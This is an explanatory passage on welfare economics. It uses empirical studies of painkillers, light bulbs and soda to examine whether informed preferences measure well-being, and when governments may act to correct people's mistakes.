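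However, we can't judge whether preferences are good evidence of welfare without some idea of what welfare is. Hausman and McPherson think that everyday knowledge about what benefits people is enough for most of economics, and that economists needn't wait for philosophers to agree on a theory of welfare. Everyday knowledge is enough in the aspirin case, since hardly anyone benefits from paying more for the same relief, but it helps less with the would-be hermit, because people disagree about whether solitude is good for someone who wants it.

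The two views often support the same correction, but they can disagree about someone who is fully informed. Suppose a smoker knows all the risks and still prefers to smoke. If preferences are only evidence of welfare, an economist can weigh hers against other evidence, such as how ill she is. If welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences, no such evidence can outweigh her preference.

### Learning from people who know more

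Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated what informed shoppers would buy by looking at what experts buy. They start with how much value a shopper thinks the brand adds, how much it really adds for her, and how much it adds to the price. She buys the brand if she thinks it adds at least as much value as it adds to the price. Suppose Bayer costs $4.30 more than the store brand, and she thinks it is worth $6 more when it is really worth $1 more. She buys Bayer, and her mistake costs her $3.30.

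The price doesn't show what the brand really adds. Bronnenberg and colleagues allowed that it might add something, such as reliability or comfort. They used purchase records from a panel of 125,114 households between 2004 and 2011, and surveyed panel members about their occupations and their knowledge of painkillers. In one survey, they asked members to name the active ingredients in five well-known brands. The average respondent got 59% right, and pharmacists got 89%.

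Households where a pharmacist did most of the shopping bought 91% of their headache pills from store brands, compared with 74% for the average household. Chefs bought 77% of their salt, sugar and baking soda from store brands, compared with 60% for the average household.

To infer from this what other shoppers would buy if they were informed, Bronnenberg and colleagues had to assume that a brand really adds the same value for both groups. Pharmacists might instead buy store brands because they are thriftier, or because they earn more or less than other people. Several checks make this less likely:

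- The comparisons allowed for income and other characteristics, and matched people who shopped in the same chain, market and quarter.
- Knowing the ingredients of painkillers did not predict buying store-brand salt or sugar, as one would expect if it were a sign of general thrift.
- Among people who knew all the ingredients and thought store brands just as safe, a medical occupation made little further difference.

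The last result suggests that pharmacists choose differently because of what they know and believe. But besides knowing facts, pharmacists know which ones matter and how to use them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing a false belief.

Bronnenberg and colleagues estimated that if everybody were as well informed about headache remedies as pharmacists and doctors, and prices stayed the same, consumers would gain the equivalent of 4% of their spending on these remedies. Total spending was about $2.9 billion a year, so the gain would be roughly $115 million a year.

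Across 241 kinds of food and drink, chefs were on average only 2% less likely than other shoppers to buy a national brand, and in 93 of those categories they were more likely to buy one. If chefs are a good guide, most people who pay extra for these brands aren't making a mistake.

The assumption fails if knowledge changes how well a product works. Suppose a shopper's faith in Bayer makes it relieve her headaches better, and this extra relief is worth $6 to her. She is right to pay $4.30 for it. If a pharmacist convinces her that the tablets are the same, she will save $4.30 but lose relief worth $6, leaving her $1.70 worse off. Bronnenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limit, which matters because experiments have found that brands affect how well painkillers work. The shopper's informed preference may be a bad guide to what benefits her while she is uninformed, as with the poet who is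 happier not knowing how ordinary her poems are.

### Telling people and asking again

Allcott and Taubinsky didn't have to assume that experts and other people were alike, because they informed people and then watched the same people choose again. Their main experiment had 1,533 participants from a representative American panel, each with $10 to spend on light bulbs. It went as follows:

1. Most participants made fifteen choices between one compact fluorescent bulb (CFL) and a package of four incandescents, at different prices.
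2. Some participants learned that eight years of light would cost $56 with incandescents and $16 with a CFL, including electricity. The others read facts about light bulbs that had nothing to do with running costs.
3. Everyone made fifteen choices at different prices.
4. The researchers picked one choice at random, sent the participant the bulbs and let her keep the change.

The information raised what people would pay for the CFL, relative to the incandescents, by an average of $2.30. When both packages cost the same, about 77% of informed participants chose the CFL, 12 percentage points more than in the other group. To check whether people were just trying to please the researchers, Allcott and Taubinsky also told some of the informed participants that CFLs contain mercury and take time to warm up. The effect was about the same.

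The average rise doesn't determine how large a subsidy should be, because a subsidy changes only the choices of people who are close to switching. Allcott and Taubinsky therefore estimated the mistakes of the people whom each increase would persuade to buy a CFL. Both packages normally cost about $4, so the figures in the last column are also the gain or loss from each switch:

| Change in the subsidy | Share of buyers who switch | What the CFL seemed worth to them, compared with the incandescents | Average mistake | Corrected value |
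|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $1 | 12.6% | −$0.50 | $2.11 | $1.61 |
| $1 to $2 | 5.2% | −$1.50 | $2.16 | $0.66 |
| $2 to $3 | 2.8% | −$2.50 | $3.41 | $0.91 |
| $3 to $4 | 3.0% | −$3.50 | $1.77 | −$1.73 |
| $10 to a ban on incandescents | 4.3% | −$15.00 | $1.77 | −$13.23 |

(The table leaves out the steps between $4 and $10, each of which also does more harm than good.)

The first dollar of subsidy mostly changes the choices of people who slightly undervalue the compact fluorescent lamp (CFL) and would prefer it if they were informed. Beyond $3, the subsidy mostly changes the choices of people who would still prefer incandescents after learning what they cost to run. The best subsidy was therefore about $3, which would produce a gain of 26 cents per package sold. A ban would cause a loss of 44 cents per package, because the harm to people who strongly prefer incandescents outweighs the benefit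 to people who were mistaken.

The estimate for the ban depends heavily on the last row. Those buyers chose incandescents at every price in the experiment, so Allcott and Taubinsky had to assume how much the buyers disliked CFLs. They based the $15 on what people said. When they assumed $12 or $20 instead, the ban still caused a loss.

The calculation also assumes that the information corrected people's mistakes about running costs and did nothing else. Allcott and Taubinsky call this a "pure nudge" and consider it perhaps the weakest part of their approach. Afterwards, only about 30% of the informed participants gave an accurate figure for the savings, and the information had a 34% larger effect on them. If we increase everyone's mistake by 34%, the ban still causes a loss, but of only 22 cents. If many buyers also had a bias that information doesn't remove, such as neglecting costs that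 come in small instalments, a ban could be beneficial. One rough calculation of this kind gives a gain of $1.22 per package.

In a second experiment, in large home-improvement stores, information had no statistically significant effect on what people bought. The shoppers may have had less to learn, or more to distract them. (In 2012, Americans bought only 23 million LED bulbs, compared with about 1.5 billion incandescents, so both experiments describe a market that has since disappeared.)

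A subsidy can't correct mistakes that point in opposite directions. If half of the people close to switching overvalue the CFL by $2 and the other half undervalue it by $2, their average mistake is zero, so the best subsidy in Allcott and Taubinsky's model is also zero. Accurate information could help both groups, because each person can use it to correct her own mistake.

### Knowing better and drinking it anyway

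People can know that soda is bad for them and still drink more of it than they think they should. Allcott, Benjamin Lockwood and Taubinsky tried to account for both ignorance and weak self-control in *Regressive Sin Taxes, With an Application to the Optimal Soda Tax* (2019). They combined household purchase records like those in the painkiller study with a survey that measured nutrition knowledge and self-control. If federal income taxes stay as they are, they estimate that the best federal tax on sugary drinks is between 1 and 2.1 cents per ounce, or about 12 to 25 cents on a twelve-ounce can. The best tax for a single city could be up to 60% lower, because people can shop outside it.

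Suppose we compare soda purchases across households to estimate how much people would drink if they knew more about nutrition and had more self-control. We have to assume that people who already have this knowledge and self-control have the same underlying taste for soda as everyone else. This is a stronger assumption than the one about aspirin. Someone who finds soda sickly has no trouble resisting it, and may say she has excellent self-control. Someone who studied nutrition may have done so because she already cared about her health. Allowing for income and age wouldn't remove these differences, so we might count a difference in taste as a mistake.

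Correcting for weak self-control also needs a different justification from correcting for ignorance. Suppose a woman decides in the morning to drink water with her lunch, but at lunch she wants soda. She may have accurate beliefs about the soda both times. If we count only her morning preference, we side with one of her attitudes against another. She gives us a reason to do so if she says, even while drinking it, that she drinks too much soda. But if she would rather enjoy soda than live slightly longer, and never regrets it, it isn't clear that she lacks self-control.

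Part of the case for a soda tax has nothing to do with correcting preferences, because illnesses caused by sugary drinks cost other people money through the health system. A government may also worry that the tax falls heavily on the poor. The paper shows that concern for the poor can support a higher tax if poorer people make larger mistakes about soda or respond more to its price, because they then gain more from drinking less.

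### Leaving conflicts unranked

All three studies involve deciding which choices to trust. Bernheim and Rangel proposed a general method for doing this in "Beyond Revealed Preference" (2009). They treat each choice as having two parts, the options available and the circumstances in which the person chooses, such as the order or description of the options. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect a person's choices from different sets of options in different circumstances.
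2. Discard any choice she made while demonstrably misunderstanding her options.
3. Rank X above Y if and only if, in the remaining choices, she never chooses Y when X is available.

Suppose the patient chooses drug A over drug B because a misprinted leaflet puts the risk of A's side effect at 1%. When she reads the true figure of 40%, she chooses B. We discard the first choice and rank B above A. Now suppose the true risk is 10%, and she chooses A after reading an accurate description of the side effect but B after watching an accurate film of it. If neither choice rests on a misunderstanding, we keep both, and the method doesn't rank the drugs. To rank them anyway, an economist would need a selection rule.

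The method also gives an interesting result for the woman with the flats. She prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, but if all three are available she still has to live somewhere. Suppose she takes X:

| Flats available | Her choice |
|---|---|
| X and Y | X |
| Y and Z | Y |
| X and Z | Z |
| X, Y and Z | X |

She never takes Y when X is available, or Z when Y is available, so X ranks above Y and Y above Z. But she takes Z in the third row and X in the fourth, when both are available, so the method doesn't rank X against Z, and this removes the cycle. The method can never produce a cycle if we know what she chooses from every set of options, because she must choose something when offered all the options that would form the cycle, and the method can't rank what she chooses below any of the others.

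This doesn't show that her preference for Z over X was a mistake. If she had taken Y from the three flats instead, the method would have left X and Y unranked. The ranking is also not transitive, since X ranks above Y and Y above Z, but X doesn't rank above Z.

We can't infer from someone's choices alone what she believed or, if she changes her choice, which choice was the mistake. We need other evidence, such as her answers to questions about the drug. Allcott and Taubinsky, using Bernheim and Rangel's terms, describe their approach as treating uninformed choices as suspect and discarding them if informed choices differ. This is reasonable for light bulbs because the information is true and concerns something most buyers care about. It would be less reasonable for the man who loses interest in dinner parties after vividly picturing his friends' digestion.

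The method doesn't help when a person has never made an informed choice, like the man who has never tasted pineapple or the wife who never learns that her husband despises her. We can then look at what other people chose, as in the painkiller study, but only if we assume they are similar to that person in the relevant ways.

### What others may do about it

Suppose we know that a CFL would be better for a particular buyer. It doesn't follow that the government may stop her from buying incandescents. The steps are:

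1. She would choose the CFL if she were informed.
2. So the CFL is better for her.
3. So the government may prevent her from buying anything else.

An informed-desire theory supports the step from 1 to 2. The step from 2 to 3 requires a principle about when people may interfere with one another, which no theory of well-being provides. Someone can accept that informed preferences determine what is good for the buyer and still think she is entitled to make her own mistakes.

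Opponents of the light-bulb law combined two different objections. Allcott and Taubinsky quote Senator Rand Paul's complaint that regulators think they "know what's best for me". He could mean that regulators are wrong about what is best for him, or that it is none of their business even if they are right. The experiment partly supports the first claim but does not address the second. About 23% of informed participants still chose incandescents when the prices were equal, and officials who assumed that everyone would benefit from a CFL were wrong about many of them.

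Mill discussed an easier case in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to cross a bridge that we know is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought we could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and he doesn't desire to fall into the river. But if there is only a risk that he will fall, we should just warn him, since he may judge the risk worth taking. By the same reasoning, we could snatch the glass of petrol from the man who takes it for gin, but we should tell the aspirin shopper what is in the tablets and let her choose.

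Mill's distinction depends on how sure we are about what the person wants and whether we can tell her the facts in time. A correction that serves an end she already has is easier to act on than a prediction about how a new experience would change her. Nobody should force the would-be hermit to live with other people because a model predicts he would come to like it.

### Sugden's objection to the planner

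Robert Sugden objects to the idea of a planner who satisfies people's purified preferences. He, Infante and Lecouteux had already argued that choosing differently in different contexts need not be an error. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he adds that economists should address their advice to citizens, not to an imaginary benevolent planner, and ask what arrangements each citizen has reason to accept. Sugden thinks people have reason to want opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for, even if their wants are unstable or inconsistent.

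On this view, Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which comes first, has an interest in a cafeteria that sells both. He has no obvious interest in a manager hiding the cake because an idealized Joe would prefer fruit. The manager may say that he is only giving Joe what Joe really wants, but he is overriding Joe's actual request for cake.

This objection is powerful when the planner has to invent the preference he claims to satisfy, but weaker when someone is mistaken about what she is buying. The aspirin shopper wants relief at a reasonable price, and the opportunity to buy either of two products isn't worth much to her if she can't tell that they are the same. An accurate label would tell her so and leave her free to buy either one. Sugden's argument therefore allows informing people, but not using their ignorance as a reason to choose for them.

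Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein reply that some influence is unavoidable. The cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and they see no reason not to choose whatever would make customers better off "as judged by themselves". If fruit goes first, customers can still choose cake. Thaler and Sunstein call this approach libertarian paternalism. But Sugden doubts that people who take the cake generally judge that they have made a mistake. If Joe is content with whichever he takes, the manager can't use Joe's judgment to decide what to put first.

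Another defence of limited paternalism appears in "Regulation for Conservatives" (2003), where Colin Camerer and colleagues argue for policies that greatly help people who are mistaken and do little or no harm to people who aren't. They call this asymmetric paternalism. Telling shoppers about running costs meets the standard easily, because someone who already knows them loses only a minute. A $3 subsidy leaves everyone free to buy incandescents, although taxpayers have to fund it. A ban does badly, at least on Allcott and Taubinsky's main estimates, because it does the most harm to informed shoppers who still want incandescents.

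Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013) and defends some outright bans. She argues that people reason badly in predictable ways, and that a law that stops them from defeating their own long-term aims can help them get what they want. The argument is serious in cases where almost everybody shares the aim and informing people has failed. It is harder to apply to light bulbs or soda, since some people who buy them are not defeating any aim of their own.

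### Following people's own values

Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius suggest a different standard for governments in "Well-Being Policy: What Standard of Well-Being?" (2015). They argue that when policymakers try to promote people's well-being, they should be guided by those people's *welfare values*, meaning what they themselves value for their own lives. The proposal, called pragmatic subjectivism, is about how governments should treat people and doesn't require that subjectivism be true. An official could believe that friendship is good for everyone, whatever they want, and still think she has no right to impose this belief on citizens who disagree.

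Welfare values can differ from the preferences people reveal through their purchases. A man may buy soda every day yet sincerely say he values his health far more than what he drinks. If so, the proposal gives officials a reason to make it easier for him to drink less, and they don't have to work out what he would want if he knew every fact about sugar. The proposal also explains why correcting the aspirin shopper's belief is respectful. She values pain relief and having money for other things, and the brand-name aspirin relieves pain no better and leaves her with less money.

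The standard still requires evidence, because people can be wrong about which policies will serve their values. It also doesn't settle what to do when citizens' values differ. Some people care more about low electricity bills and others about the light in their living room, so a ban will serve one group at the other's expense. Officials who want to respect both groups have a reason to prefer providing information, or perhaps a subsidy, even if a ban would save more money.

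The proposal is most troubling when applied to people whose values reflect the bad conditions they grew up in. For the woman whose upbringing taught her to value obeying her husband, a well-being policy that followed her values might help her obey him better. A government may still have good reason to open schools to girls and protect women's right to work. But on this proposal, the reason would have to come from justice or from the values of the women who want these things, not from a claim to know better than she does what makes her life go well.
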